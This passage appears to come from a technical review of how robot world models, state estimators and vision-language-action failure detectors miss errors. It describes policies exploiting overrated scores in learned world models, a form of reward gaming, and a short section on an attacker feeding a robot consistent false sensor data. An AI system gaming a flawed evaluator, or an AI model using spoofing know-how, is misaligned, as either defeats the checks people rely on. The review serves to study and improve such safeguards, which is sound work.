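Image scores can miss important errors, however, because a cup that slips out of a gripper changes only a small part of the picture. *DreamTrue* (2026) tested world models on 240 sequences of actions from four VLAs and found that the baseline model tended to show completed tasks after failed grasps. Its predicted success rates were off by an average of 12.9 percentage points. According to the line fitted to its results, a robot that always failed would appear to succeed about 9 percent of the time. Additional training reduced the average error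 to 7.1 points. Other developers train a model on its own predictions or add noise to its inputs, but *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) concludes that no remedy so far eliminates the problem.

### Training inside a learned model

Trial and error on a physical robot is slow and can damage it, so developers increasingly train policies, the programs that choose a robot's actions, inside learned world models. Training strengthens whatever the model scores as success. Suppose a firm grip on a cup works eight times in ten and a quick pinch works three times in ten, but the model predicts that the pinch will work nine times in ten. Training inside the model will favour the pinch. The more movements the policy tries, the more likely it is to find some that the model overrates, and training favours them because of their inflated scores. *RENEW* (2026) calls it model exploitation when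 a policy earns high scores in the model that do not carry over to the real environment.

The problem grows as the policy changes, because the policy starts to make movements that were rare in the model's training data, and the model predicts these less accurately. Jiang and colleagues observed this with LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. The policy's success rate in their learned model of LIBERO could keep rising while its success rate in LIBERO itself lagged behind. The gap narrowed when they updated the model with rollouts (complete attempts at a task) by the improved policy.

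They also checked whether the model just needed more data, and found that it needed examples of what the improved policy did. Training with 1,500 rollouts by the original policy produced a success rate of 75.8 percent on two groups of tasks. Adding 1,000 more by the same policy raised this only to 77.5 percent, while adding 1,000 by the improved policy instead raised it to 82.5 percent.

Another approach is to trust the model less where it seems unreliable. In *HaWMPO*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a second network to estimate how unreliable each imagined sequence was, and reduced the reward accordingly. Average success in LIBERO was 63.7 percent, compared with 60.9 percent when they ran a version of Jiang and colleagues' method without its updates to the world model. On a physical robot, the policy succeeded in 32 of 40 attempts, up from 27 before the training. This is encouraging,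 but the sample is small.

There is also a mathematical reason to expect some exploitation. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) writes $J_T(\pi)$ for the total reward that policy π can expect if the world behaves as described by *T*. A learned model $\hat{T}$ is exploitable if there are two policies with

$$J_T(\pi) > J_T(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\hat{T}}(\pi') > J_{\hat{T}}(\pi)$$

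so that the model prefers the policy that is actually worse. The paper proves that when the set of possible policies is large enough, such a pair exists unless the model ranks all the policies exactly as the world does, or one of the two rankings treats them all as equal. The theorem doesn't say that training will find the pair, or that the difference will be large. The paper also derives a planning horizon within which any reversal stays below a chosen size.

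Short planning horizons seem to help. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found little difference between predicted and actual rewards on a simulated balancing task, probably because its planner looked only a short way ahead and made a new plan at every step. Imperfect models can also be good enough to compare policies. In *PlayWorld* (2026), success rates predicted by a learned model had a correlation of 0.88 with those measured on real robots.

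### Comparing predicted and actual futures

When a network predicts the results of its actions, researchers can compare each prediction with what then happens. *Is the Future Compatible?* (Ruan, Hsiao and colleagues, 2026) reports this comparison in simulation for two networks that predict both images and actions. Cosmos-Policy, which generates the two together, used one arm on 24 kitchen tasks. LingBot-VA, which predicts the images first and then works out the actions, used two arms on about 50 tasks. The consistency score was $e^{-0.1d}$, where *d* is the mean squared difference between compressed versions of the predicted and actual images, so a perfect prediction scores 1.

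Successful attempts were generally more consistent than failed ones. After adjusting for differences between tasks, the gap was 0.76 standard deviations for Cosmos-Policy and 0.99 for LingBot-VA. When the researchers used the consistency score to predict success, the AUCs were 0.77 and 0.88. An AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing would give 0.5. But they calculated these figures only on tasks where successes had the higher average score, which leaves out tasks where a higher score tended to indicate failure.

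In tasks of this kind, such as turning on a kitchen tap, the robot often stalled and the scene stopped changing. The network then accurately predicted an almost motionless scene. Across all attempts, consistency tended to be lower when the scene changed more, with correlations of −0.47 and −0.35.

*GreenWAM* reports that in 19 of 20 failures in unaltered scenes, the network correctly predicted what the robot went on to do, such as dropping an object beside its target. In those 19 cases the robot chose the wrong action despite an accurate forecast, so no check for mismatches between forecast and outcome would have caught the failure.

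Ruan and colleagues also used consistency to choose actions. The network generated eight possible futures, and the robot followed the one closest to their average. The success rate rose from 66.6 to 67.3 percent on the kitchen tasks, which is about eight more successes in 1,200 attempts and could easily be chance. On the two-armed tasks it rose from 90.2 to 93.0 percent, or about 14 more successes in 500 attempts.

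A mistake about the present can lead to a wrong forecast. In one example, the network predicted that a door would be closed when it was open, and the robot carried out an unsuitable action and got stuck. The images had contradicted the forecast. But once a robot is stuck and nothing around it moves, a forecast of no change is likely to be right, so the consistency score can recover while the task remains unfinished.

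## Why a false model can look correct from the inside

The robot that got stuck at an open door had images that contradicted its forecast, so a better check could have found the mistake. But sometimes the world a robot's model describes would have produced exactly the same sensor readings as the actual world. In that case, no check of the readings the robot has received can show that its model is wrong.

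### Two worlds with the same readings

The argument has three premises:

1. The robot has nothing to go on except its observations and the record of its own actions.
2. It judges its observations by comparing them with its own model's predictions.
3. If two worlds give the same observations whatever the robot does, no test can separate them.

It follows that a robot whose model describes one of these worlds can't find out that it is in the other.

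*Equivalent Environments and Covering Spaces for Robots* (Weinstein and LaValle, 2024) builds a mathematical theory on the assumption that a robot has access only to its sequence of motor commands and sensor readings. These readings include a warning from a nurse, which reaches the robot through a microphone or a touchscreen. A stored floor plan is part of the robot's model and may be out of date.

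Robots commonly compare observations with their own predictions, but an engineer could build one that works differently. The proof below covers every possible test, so the conclusion holds either way. The practice still matters because a robot that looks only at its own prediction errors may also miss evidence it already has.

To prove the last premise, call the two worlds *A* and *B*, and write $h_t$ for the history of all actions and observations up to step *t*. In world *A*, the probability of a history is

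$$P_A(h_t) = P_A(h_{t-1})\; \pi(u_t \mid h_{t-1})\; P_A(z_t \mid h_{t-1}, u_t)$$

Here π is the robot's rule for choosing its next action. It depends only on the history, so it is the same in both worlds. The last factor, the probability of the next observation, is also the same in both by assumption. So if every history up to step *t* − 1 has the same probability in *A* as in *B*, then so does every history up to step *t*. Before the first step there is only the empty history, which has the same probability in both worlds, so the probabilities match at every later step too.

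A test is any rule that gives each history *h* a probability *a*(*h*) of raising the alarm. Therefore

$$P_A(\text{alarm}) = \sum_h a(h)\,P_A(h) = \sum_h a(h)\,P_B(h) = P_B(\text{alarm})$$

A detector that raises the alarm in 90 percent of runs when the model is false also raises it in 90 percent of runs when the model is true. A faster computer or a larger neural network changes *a*(*h*), but the two alarm rates stay equal.

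Weinstein and LaValle work with sensors that have no noise, and their simplest example compares a circle with a line. A robot going round a ring-shaped corridor receives the same readings as one going along an endless straight corridor in which the same doors recur at the same intervals. This holds for any sensor that responds only to the robot's place on the ring. A robot mapping a real building has the same problem whenever it reaches a place that looks familiar, because it must decide whether it has returned or found a second, similar place. Virtual-reality headsets can fool people in this way too, using a technique called redirected walking to lead them in circles while they believe they are walking straight ahead.

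The limit also matters when the two worlds match only approximately. Let δ be the largest difference between the probabilities that *A* and *B* give to any set of histories. A detector's alarm rates in the two worlds can then differ by at most δ. If δ is 0.05, a detector that raises false alarms in 1 percent of runs can catch the false model in at most 6 percent. Majumdar, Mei and Pacelli (2022), in *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Robot Control*, derive a related limit on performance. They use the amount of task-relevant information a sensor provides to calculate an upper limit on the expected reward of any robot with that sensor, for instance when avoiding obstacles with a noisy depth sensor.

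The proof is conditional, so it doesn't show that a robot's actual mistakes are of this kind.

 Ordinary sensor faults show better how often the condition holds.

### The residual and its test

The usual self-check in a robot uses the residual, which is the difference between what the model predicted a sensor would read and what it read. A residual is only suspicious if it is large for the circumstances. The Kalman filter, which stores a belief as a best estimate with a variance, provides the scale. For a single distance, let *P* be the variance of the predicted distance and *R* the variance of the sensor noise. With *r* for the residual, the test value is

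$$d = \frac{r^2}{P + R}$$

If the model is right, *d* follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom and exceeds 3.84 only 5 percent of the time. Gammelli and colleagues give the version for several readings at once, which uses matrices and a higher limit. They recommend it for rejecting outliers and detecting faults.

Suppose a range sensor with noise of 0.1 m and an unknown constant bias of 0.5 m measures a fixed distance of 5 m. The filter starts with no prior estimate, so its estimate is always the average of the readings so far. After 100 readings the estimate is about 5.5 m, with a reported uncertainty of 0.1/√100 = 0.01 m, so the error is about 50 times the reported uncertainty.

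The next residual, with *e* for the noise in the new reading and $\bar{e}$ for the average noise in the first hundred, is

$$r = (5 + 0.5 + e) - (5 + 0.5 + \bar{e}) = e - \bar{e}$$

The bias cancels, so the test value averages 1 and exceeds 3.84 in 5 percent of readings, as it would with an unbiased sensor. An unbiased sensor facing a wall at 5.5 m would produce the same readings, so this common fault meets the condition of the proof as long as the robot stands still and has no other source of information.

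A sudden change, by contrast, can trigger the alarm immediately. Suppose that after the 100 readings somebody pushes the measured object half a metre further away. The residual is then about 0.5 m, the variance *P* + *R* is 0.0001 + 0.01, and the test value is about 25. Even with noise, the test value for the next reading exceeds the limit more than 99 times in 100. A knock that shifted the sensor's readings by half a metre would give the same value, so the alarm doesn't show whether the object or the sensor has changed. Software that discards the reading as an outlier will correctly ignore a glitch, but it will also ignore a real movement of the object.

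Slow drift in a sensor is harder to catch than a jump. If a filter allows the distance to change by about 1 cm between readings and the sensor's bias grows by 1 mm each time, the prediction lags the drifting readings by about 1 cm. A residual that small is hard to notice in 10 cm of noise, so detecting the drift requires looking at many residuals together. *Fault-Tolerant Spacecraft Attitude Determination using State Estimation Techniques* (2025) uses a moving average of the test values to catch slow drifts and shifts in calibration. In this example, averaging the residuals themselves is more sensitive because it keeps their sign, but it would still take about 430 readings to reveal the drift, and by then the distance would be wrong by more than 40 cm. The average would also be the same if the wall were really receding by 1 mm per reading.

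### Why the reported uncertainty stays small

One might expect the filter at least to become less certain when its readings make no sense. In a linear Kalman filter it doesn't. If the distance is fixed, the variance after each reading follows from

$$K = \frac{P}{P + R}, \qquad P_{\text{new}} = (1 - K)\,P$$

where *K* is the weight that the filter gives to the new reading. The reading itself, *z*, appears in neither equation. The general version with matrices has the same property. An engineer could therefore have calculated the 0.01 m before switching the robot on, from the number of readings and the assumed noise. If the hundred readings had jumped about between 2 m and 9 m, the filter would still have reported 0.01 m. The figure describes how precise the estimate would be if the model were right.

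Designers can make a filter's reported uncertainty depend on its sensor readings. Gammelli and colleagues describe filters that raise a sensor's assumed noise when its recent residuals have been large. In an extended Kalman filter, which approximates curved relationships with straight lines around the current estimate, the readings also affect the reported uncertainty indirectly. But a constant bias leaves the residuals at their normal size, so neither method reacts to it.

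The engineer can also have the filter estimate the bias as another unknown. With a single sensor and a fixed distance, the readings determine only the sum of the distance and the bias, 5.5 m. Suppose the engineer sets the filter to allow for a bias of about 0.3 m in either direction. The filter still estimates the distance at 5.5 m, but it now gives an uncertainty of about 0.3 m instead of 0.01 m. This is an improvement because the robot can keep a larger margin. However, the 0.3 m comes from the engineer's suspicion of the sensor, and more readings will not reduce it.

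### Acting and looking again

By moving, a robot can sometimes distinguish worlds that look alike from one spot. Suppose the sensor reads every distance 10 percent too long. At 5 m it reads 5.5 m, just like the sensor with the constant bias. If the robot drives 1 m towards the wall, the reading falls by 1.1 m, but the wheels have rolled only 1 m, and comparing the two reveals the fault. This comparison doesn't reveal the constant bias, which cancels when one reading is subtracted from another. To detect that bias, the robot has to drive on until its bumper touches the wall and the sensor still reads half a metre.

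*Input design for maximizing statistical detection of parametric faults* (2026) shows that, in a linear system, a parametric fault adds a term to the residual whose size depends on past inputs. Engineers can therefore plan a series of movement commands that makes the fault easier to detect.

This objection is strong for most robots because the proof requires two worlds to give the same observations under every action, and few pairs of worlds in a hospital are that alike. But a robot tries only the actions that suit its model, as when it avoids a door that its map shows as closed, so the two worlds only have to give the same readings along the routes it takes. A designer can reduce this problem by making the robot explore, though exploring takes time. Some checks are also unsafe at normal speed. The surest way to find out whether an apparently empty doorway contains a glass door is to touch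 it, which is harmless only if the robot moves very slowly.

A robot can also alter its surroundings. Weinstein and LaValle recall earlier work in which robots with very simple sensors drop recognisable pebbles. Such a robot would find its pebble after one lap of the ring-shaped corridor, but would never find it in the endless straight corridor if it kept going forward. Their own theory applies only to robots that leave no marks.

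### A second sensor and a third

Suppose the robot has another range sensor with the same noise but no bias. One sensor reads about 5.5 m and the other about 5.0 m. The difference has a variance of 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02, so the test value is about 12.5, well above the limit. The robot now has evidence that something is wrong, but it can't tell which sensor is at fault because it doesn't know the true distance and both readings are equally plausible.

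*Efficient Sensor Fault Detection Using Group Testing* (2015) applies the comparison to larger sets of sensors. The method splits a group in two, estimates the state separately from each half and checks whether the estimates agree. A disagreement shows that the group contains a faulty sensor. To identify the faulty sensor, the method tests several groups and calculates which faults would best explain all the results.

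Without such a comparison, the extra sensor can give false reassurance. The standard formula for combining two equally precise estimates averages them and gives a smaller uncertainty than either has alone, however far apart they are. After 100 readings from each sensor, the combined estimate is 5.25 m with a reported uncertainty of 0.007 m. The error has halved, but the robot now has high confidence in a distance that neither sensor's readings support. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that combining sensors can mask a fault without identifying the sensor responsible.

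With a third sensor the robot can take a vote. If the readings are 5.5, 5.0 and 5.0 m, it can discard the odd one out, provided that no more than one sensor is faulty. Consider a yes-or-no question, such as whether somebody is in the corridor, where two wrong answers automatically agree. If each sensor is wrong 1 percent of the time, independently of the others, the majority is wrong with probability

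$$3 \times 0.01^2 \times 0.99 + 0.01^3 \approx 0.0003$$

This is more than 30 times better than a single sensor. But if there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance of an event that misleads all three sensors at once, the probability of a wrong majority rises to about 0.0013, and the shared event accounts for more than three quarters of it. Making each sensor ten times more reliable would hardly help, because the total could not fall below 0.001. For example, when a nurse is crouching behind a linen trolley, three sensors on the front of the robot will all indicate that nobody is there.

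### Causes that sensors share

Possenti and colleagues reviewed faults in the cameras, lidars and radars of self-driving cars. Methods for combining sensor data often assume that the sensors deteriorate independently. This is reasonable when low sun blinds a camera, since the radar still measures distances. The assumption can fail when software delays or freezes the data before they are combined, or when the calibration shifts. If vibration moves one sensor slightly relative to another, each still appears to work properly, but the positions they give for the same object no longer match.

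Faults can also reinforce each other. A crack in a lens may let in moisture, which distorts the image differently as the condensation changes. Possenti and colleagues warn that such a combination can look like ordinary clutter, so the software may accept it as part of the scene. A detector designed for single faults may miss it.

A program released with the paper inserts 94 kinds of simulated fault into recorded data. One is a silent camera failure, in which the program keeps repeating the last good image. In a quiet corridor, a frozen image fits the prediction almost perfectly, so the usual residual test would probably miss it, because that test reacts only when the difference between image and prediction is too large. Checking that the images' timestamps and order make sense would be more useful here. In another simulated fault, the images arrive up to 0.8 seconds late, during which somebody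 walking at 1.4 metres per second covers about 1.1 metres. The severity levels don't come from measurements on damaged sensors, and the paper tests no detectors, so it explains how shared faults arise but doesn't show how common they are.

If a robot calculates its position once from lidar and once from camera images, and both calculations use the same outdated floor plan, the results may agree because of the error in the plan. Gammelli and colleagues warn against treating such estimates as independent and describe covariance intersection, a more cautious formula for combining estimates when the correlation between them is unknown. For two estimates of a distance with an uncertainty of 0.1 m each, the usual formula for independent estimates gives a combined uncertainty of 0.07 m, while covariance intersection gives 0.1 m. This prevents the robot from counting the same information twice, but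 if both estimates contain the same half-metre error, so will the result.

### A kidnapped robot and two identical corridors

Robots that navigate with a particle filter often check whether they are lost. After each reading, the filter weights every guess about the robot's position by how probable the reading would be at that position, then rescales the weights to sum to one. Rescaling removes a warning sign, because the weights can look the same when every guess fits the reading badly as when every guess fits it well.

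Augmented Monte Carlo localization keeps the missing information by recording the average fit before rescaling. Thrun et al. (2005), in *Probabilistic robotics*, credit the method to Dieter Fox. Let $\ell_t$ be the average probability of the current reading across all the guesses. The filter maintains two running averages of it, one that changes slowly and one that changes fast:

$$\ell_{\text{slow}} \leftarrow (1-\alpha_{\text{slow}})\,\ell_{\text{slow}} + \alpha_{\text{slow}}\,\ell_t, \qquad \ell_{\text{fast}} \leftarrow (1-\alpha_{\text{fast}})\,\ell_{\text{fast}} + \alpha_{\text{fast}}\,\ell_t$$

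It then replaces a share of the guesses with random ones from all over the map:

$$p_{\text{random}} = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{\ell_{\text{fast}}}{\ell_{\text{slow}}}\right)$$

Suppose the average fit has been steady at 0.8, with $\alpha_{\text{slow}} = 0.01$ and $\alpha_{\text{fast}} = 0.2$. A porter then carries the robot to another ward, and the fit drops to 0.1. After one reading, the filter replaces 17 percent of the guesses with random ones, and after five readings it replaces 57 percent. If a random guess lands near the robot's true position, it fits the readings well, and the filter soon makes many copies of it. The fit then recovers, and the filter stops adding random guesses.

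The method compares the present fit with the past fit, so it can stop detecting a bad fit that persists. If no guess landed near the right place, the slow average would also fall, and after 500 readings the share of random guesses would be down to about 4 percent. If a robot started out in the wrong place with a poor but steady fit, there would be no drop to detect.

Ranjbar Divkoti and Aguiar (2026), in *Monte Carlo-Based Indoor UAV Localization in Dynamic Environments*, used a version of this method on a small drone with only four range sensors and a measured heading. In simulated rooms the average position error was about 5 cm, while a standard particle filter's error reached 12.3 cm when obstacles moved. Their filter also discards readings that don't fit the map, which can interfere with the self-check. If the position estimate is so wrong that the filter discards all four readings, neither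 of the self-check's averages changes and the filter adds no random guesses. This was rare in their experiments, and they suggest letting all the readings back in when it happens several times in a row. They also caution that particle filters tend to be overconfident, so a tight cluster of guesses doesn't guarantee a small error.

Thrun et al. note that people in a corridor make range readings shorter, never longer, so a filter can discard surprisingly short readings and keep surprisingly long ones. Fox and colleagues tested a filter of this type by moving the robot's true position at random moments in recorded data. The robot found its position again about as quickly as it did without a filter.

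Suppose the porter leaves the robot at the same spot one floor up, in an identical corridor. The fit stays at 0.8, so the two averages remain equal and the filter adds no random guesses. Even if the software scattered guesses over both floors, those on the upper floor would fit no better than those on the lower. At best, the robot could report that it was equally likely to be on either floor, which would be a reason to ask someone.

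Vineyards cause this problem because their rows look similar. *Semantic Landmark Particle Filter for Robot Localisation in Vineyards* (2026) describes filters that could place the robot in a neighbouring row after it turned at the end of a row. The laser readings matched the wrong row well enough for the error to persist, and the estimated path looked smooth. A filter that also used recognisable landmarks switched rows more often, but its mistakes were shorter, so it placed the robot in the correct row more of the time.

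Images can be ambiguous in the same way. *Topometric Autonomous Vehicle Localization by Combining Visual Embeddings and Feed-Forward 3D Models* (2026) includes a test on a stretch of route where the nine stored images that best matched the camera's view all came from the wrong places. Software that relied on these matches alone placed the vehicle in the wrong part of the map. When the software also used the belief it had built up along the route, its estimate stayed close to the true position. The researchers picked this stretch because it was difficult, so the test shows how the method can help but not how often it does. Relying on an earlier belief would make matters worse for a robot that somebody had just carried to another floor.

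### Believing that some belief is false

A robot could assume that its model contains errors. Suppose its object list has 300 entries, each correct with probability 0.99, and the errors are independent. The probability that the whole list is correct is $0.99^{300}$, or about 5 percent. The robot should therefore be about 95 percent sure that at least one entry is false, even though each entry is almost certainly true. Philosophers call this the preface paradox, after an author who believes every sentence in a book but admits in the preface that the book must contain mistakes.

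Admitting that some of its beliefs may be wrong doesn't help an agent find which ones. It can't consistently believe both that the trolley is ten metres away and that this belief is false, because accepting the second means giving up the first. Any false beliefs it still has are among those it takes to be true. People have the same limit. General doubt can justify driving more slowly everywhere, but it can't help a robot work out which corridor to slow down in.

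Designers can add an option for unknown things to the model. The filter whose only options were door and wall could have a third, "something else", with a starting probability of 1 percent and both sensor reports equally likely under it. Suppose the robot stops at an open lift, where the sensor reports a door ten times and no door ten times. Real doors and walls rarely produce such a mixture, so the probability of "something else" rises from 1 to about 64 percent. The extra option helps only when the unknown thing produces different reports from the known ones. If the lift produces the same reports as a door, the filter will classify it as a door.

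### Deliberate deception

Sensor readings rarely fit a false model perfectly under natural conditions, but an attacker who controls the sensor data can try to make them fit by supplying readings from an invented world. If those readings are consistent with each other and with the robot's movements, the residuals stay normal and the proof applies without change.

If an attacker feeds a robot a recording of an empty corridor, the robot can expose it by making small, unpredictable movements that the recording doesn't match. An attacker who can adjust the false data to each movement gets past that check. The robot then needs information from a source the attacker doesn't control, such as a separate sensor or a person standing in the corridor.

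## How well learned robots detect that something is wrong

When something is wrong, a robot's cameras often show it. For example, if a robot arm reaches for an infusion pump that a nurse has taken away, the images show an empty shelf. To test whether vision-language-action models (VLAs) respond to such evidence, researchers alter a scene and record what the arm does.

### Missing, replaced and moved objects

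Many of these tests start from the simulated tasks in LIBERO. Its test scenes are almost identical to its training scenes, and leading VLAs complete more than 90 percent of the tasks. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) made larger changes to them. In one task, the robot is told to put the salad dressing in a basket. When the researchers replaced the dressing with alphabet soup, the arm picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle, the arm went to the usual spot and closed its gripper on nothing.

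After the objects in one group of tasks were moved, OpenVLA and π0 never succeeded in 50 attempts per task, while π0.5 succeeded 38 percent of the time. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) describes a test that changed only the instruction. In one case, the arm was told to pick up the butter but still picked up the alphabet soup, as in the original task.

In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) swapped the target with another object in five tasks and tested six VLAs. They recorded where the gripper first closed, because a low success rate doesn't show where the arm went. Five of the six closed the gripper almost exclusively at the target's old position, where the other object now stood. The sixth, π0.5, usually did the same but reached the moved target in 42 of 200 attempts.

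π0.5 located the target object in the image, but the arm mostly went elsewhere. The evidence that it located the object comes from attention, the weights that determine how much one part of a network draws on another. The part of π0.5 that processes the object's name drew on the object's new location at 6.4 times the average for the image.

The researchers then blocked two routes by which the instruction influences the movements, an image route and a direct route that bypasses the image. By a stricter count, the unmodified π0.5 reached the moved target in 29 of 200 attempts. Blocking the image route reduced this to 0, and blocking the direct route raised it to 64. So the object's location did influence the arm, but a learned link between the instruction and the old location usually outweighed it. In a larger test, strengthening the image route and suppressing the direct route raised task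 success from 16.6 to 40.8 percent.

This makes it hard to say what π0.5 believes about the object, since a probe might give the right position while the arm reaches for the wrong one.

### Instructions that do not fit the scene

An instruction can also be wrong about the scene. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) distinguishes a missing referent, where the named object isn't there, from a false premise, where the instruction assumes a state that doesn't match the scene, as when a robot is told to close a drawer that is already closed.

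For *ConflictVLA-Bench*, Hou, Wu and Chang (2026) wrote 1,413 instructions that contradicted themselves or the scene, or asked for something physically impossible. They gave each instruction to eight VLAs, with and without an added request to check it first. For comparison, they also ran each VLA from the same starting position with a valid instruction. The contradictions reduced completion of the original task by at least 17.3 percentage points for every VLA, and by 56.2 points for OpenVLA.

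When a VLA succeeded with the valid instruction but failed with the contradictory one, the arm often still approached the original target, and its early movements stayed similar. This behavior is called Failed Persistence, and asking the VLAs to check the instruction did not reliably change it. That drop therefore does not necessarily mean that the VLAs had noticed the problem and held back.

The training data probably explain this. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* that each demonstration begins with an instruction and ends when somebody has completed the task. Some developers also delete the moments when the robot stands still, so their data contain no examples of waiting. The researchers gave six VLAs an empty instruction from 200 starting positions each, and the arm moved every time. Five of the six completed a task nobody had requested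 in 30.5 to 94.0 percent of attempts. When the instruction described an impossible action, two versions of NVIDIA's GR00T also completed unrequested tasks in 61 to 73 percent of attempts.

Jang and colleagues tried three remedies. Adding "if no task is given do not move" to the instruction stopped none of the VLAs. The second remedy compared the movements a VLA planned for the given instruction with those it planned for an empty one, and held the arm still if they were nearly the same. This worked for five of the six VLAs when the input contained no task, but it offers little protection against impossible instructions, which can change the planned movements just as valid ones do. The third remedy was to train GR00T to hold still when it received no task. The retrained versions never completed a task when given none, but only one of the three kept the arm reliably in place, and impossible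 instructions still made the arm move.

A mobile robot must also search a room before it can conclude that something is missing. *VLN-NF* (2026) introduces a test in which a navigating agent has to report "not found" when the named object is absent. Adding that option to an existing system could make it give up too early. Requests for absent objects are fairly ordinary, because people misremember where things are. In a study the paper cites, they did so in about one in seven trials.

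### Reading a failure score from the network

Since VLAs rarely stop by themselves, developers add a separate detector. Researchers often compare detectors with the one described in *SAFE* (2025). To build it, developers run a VLA many times and label each rollout a success or a failure. They save the network's internal activations at every step and train a small second network to convert these into a failure score. In use, the detector raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold.

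SAFE resembles the probes that read facts such as "the bowl is on the plate" from OpenVLA, but it estimates how the rollout will end. It can give a high score without indicating what is wrong.

If a robot carries a cup correctly for 20 seconds and then drops it, SAFE's training labels all 20 seconds as failure. *FailureSpot* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026) shows cases where the resulting alarms came too early or too late. Its remedy is to have people mark when the failure began, but only in the rollouts where the detector is least certain.

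*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a detector without using human marks of when each failure starts. Training requires the highest score in a failed rollout to exceed the highest score in a successful one, and encourages scores within a failed rollout to be higher after their sharpest rise than before it. The resulting alarms were close to the moments that people had marked as the start of the failure.

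### How a conformal threshold works

A failure score needs a threshold to trigger an alarm. SAFE and many later detectors use a conformal threshold, which developers set from past successful rollouts. This keeps the false alarm rate below a chosen level α, provided that new rollouts resemble the past ones. Scores can rise and fall during a normal task, so the threshold usually varies over time.

In a simple version, the developers first average the scores of some successful rollouts at each step *t*, which gives $\mu_t$. They then take *n* other successful rollouts and find the furthest that each one's score $s_{j,t}$ ever rose above this average:

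$$m_j = \max_t\,(s_{j,t} - \mu_t)$$

They sort these values from smallest to largest and choose the one in position *k*. The alarm level is

$$\delta_t = \mu_t + m_{(k)}, \qquad k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 rollouts and α = 0.05, *k* is 95. If a new successful rollout comes from the same conditions, its largest rise is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. It lands above the 95th old value in 5 cases out of 100, so the false-alarm rate is 5 percent.

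The number of successful rollouts limits how low a false-alarm rate the calculation can guarantee. With only 14, the highest threshold it can set is the largest of the 14 values, which guarantees a false-alarm rate of at most 1 in 15, or about 7 percent. Guaranteeing 5 percent requires at least 19 successful rollouts.

The guarantee is calculated only from successful rollouts, so it can't limit how many failures the detector misses. Even a detector that produced random scores would satisfy it. With α = 0.05, such a detector would raise an alarm in 5 percent of successful rollouts and 5 percent of failed ones, missing 95 percent of failures.

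The guarantee also applies per rollout, so a hospital robot that makes 200 successful deliveries a day could raise ten false alarms in that time and stay within the 5 percent limit.

### Detectors that use predictions and plans

SAFE needs access to the VLA's activations. *Foresight* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses a learned world model instead. The model takes the recent camera images and the movements the VLA is about to make, and predicts what will follow as a list of 1,408 numbers. A second network takes the predictions made so far and outputs a failure score. Foresight learns which sequences of predictions tend to end in failure, rather than calculating a residual.

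The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures that trigger an alarm and the share of successes that don't. Guessing gives 0.5. They tested Foresight and SAFE on three sets of simulated tasks:

| Tasks | Average steps | Foresight | SAFE (better version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Long | 253 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| ManiSkill-Long | 1,484 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| BEHAVIOR-1K | 8,557 | 0.78 | 0.64 |

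Both detectors did worse on longer tasks, though the tasks also differed in other ways. BEHAVIOR-1K, for example, involves driving around a household as well as handling objects. For each detector and set of tasks, the researchers reported the α that gave the highest balanced accuracy. Someone installing the detector in a new place would not know that value in advance.

Foresight can work with a control network it was not trained on, but not reliably. On a physical arm, a detector trained on rollouts by π0.5 reached 0.82 on rollouts by a simpler network, ACT. A detector trained on ACT's rollouts reached only 0.52 on π0.5's, about the same as guessing. Zhang, Lu and colleagues suggest that this detector mistook π0.5's recoveries for failures, because π0.5 sometimes recovered from mistakes that usually ended in failure for ACT.

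Both SAFE and Foresight require failed rollouts for training, which can be costly or dangerous to collect on a physical robot. Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, combine two signals that don't need them. The first measures how unusual the VLA's activations are. If *f* is the current list of activations, and μ and Σ are the average and covariance of the activations on the training data, the distance is

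$$(f-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(f-\mu)$$

This is the many-variable form of the test that divides a squared residual by its expected variance. A large value means the network is in a state it rarely or never entered on the training data.

The second signal compares successive plans. A VLA may plan 50 movements, carry out the first 10 and then plan again, which leaves 40 old movements to compare with the new ones. Large, persistent disagreements suggest that the robot no longer has a stable plan. VLA-FAIL raises an alarm if either signal crosses its own conformal threshold.

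Seligmann and colleagues tested the signals on physical robots with two VLAs, X-VLA and π0.5. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a detector that can catch every failure without a false alarm. With X-VLA, the comparison of plans scored 0.97 on a task with cups and 0.83 on a task with a drawer, while the activations scored 0.78 and 0.90. The combination scored 0.93 on the cups and 0.91 on the drawer. With π0.5, the combination scored only 0.63 and 0.68.

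An arm that reaches steadily for an empty spot may have consistent plans, so the second signal could fail to reveal the error. The first signal might react to the altered scene, but unusual activations don't always mean failure. Park and colleagues tested a similar distance measure on OpenVLA and found a balanced accuracy of 0.67 on familiar tasks and 0.51 on new ones.

Comparisons between detectors depend heavily on the VLA. In *ReAP*, Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) tested one version of SAFE on the same ten tasks with two VLAs, and its balanced accuracy was 0.53 with OpenVLA and 0.87 with π0. With OpenVLA, the detector FIPER had a slightly higher balanced accuracy than their own system (0.81 versus 0.77), but its alarms came later, on average 81 percent of the way through a failed rollout compared with 33 percent. These averages count each missed failure as 100 percent. If a delivery robot's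 alarm is correct but comes near the end of the trip, the robot may already have passed the patient it was approaching.

### What a balanced accuracy of 0.78 means in use

Suppose 5 percent of a robot's rollouts fail, and its detector misses 22 percent of failures and raises false alarms in 22 percent of successes. The detector's balanced accuracy is then 0.78, like Foresight's on the longest tasks. Out of 1,000 rollouts, 50 fail, and the detector catches 39 of them. It also raises false alarms in 209 of the 950 successes, so only 39 of its 248 alarms are real, or about one in six.

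The assumption of equal error rates is probably close to correct. The researchers chose an α of 0.20 for those tasks. If the false-alarm rate was near that, the detector caught about 76 percent of failures.

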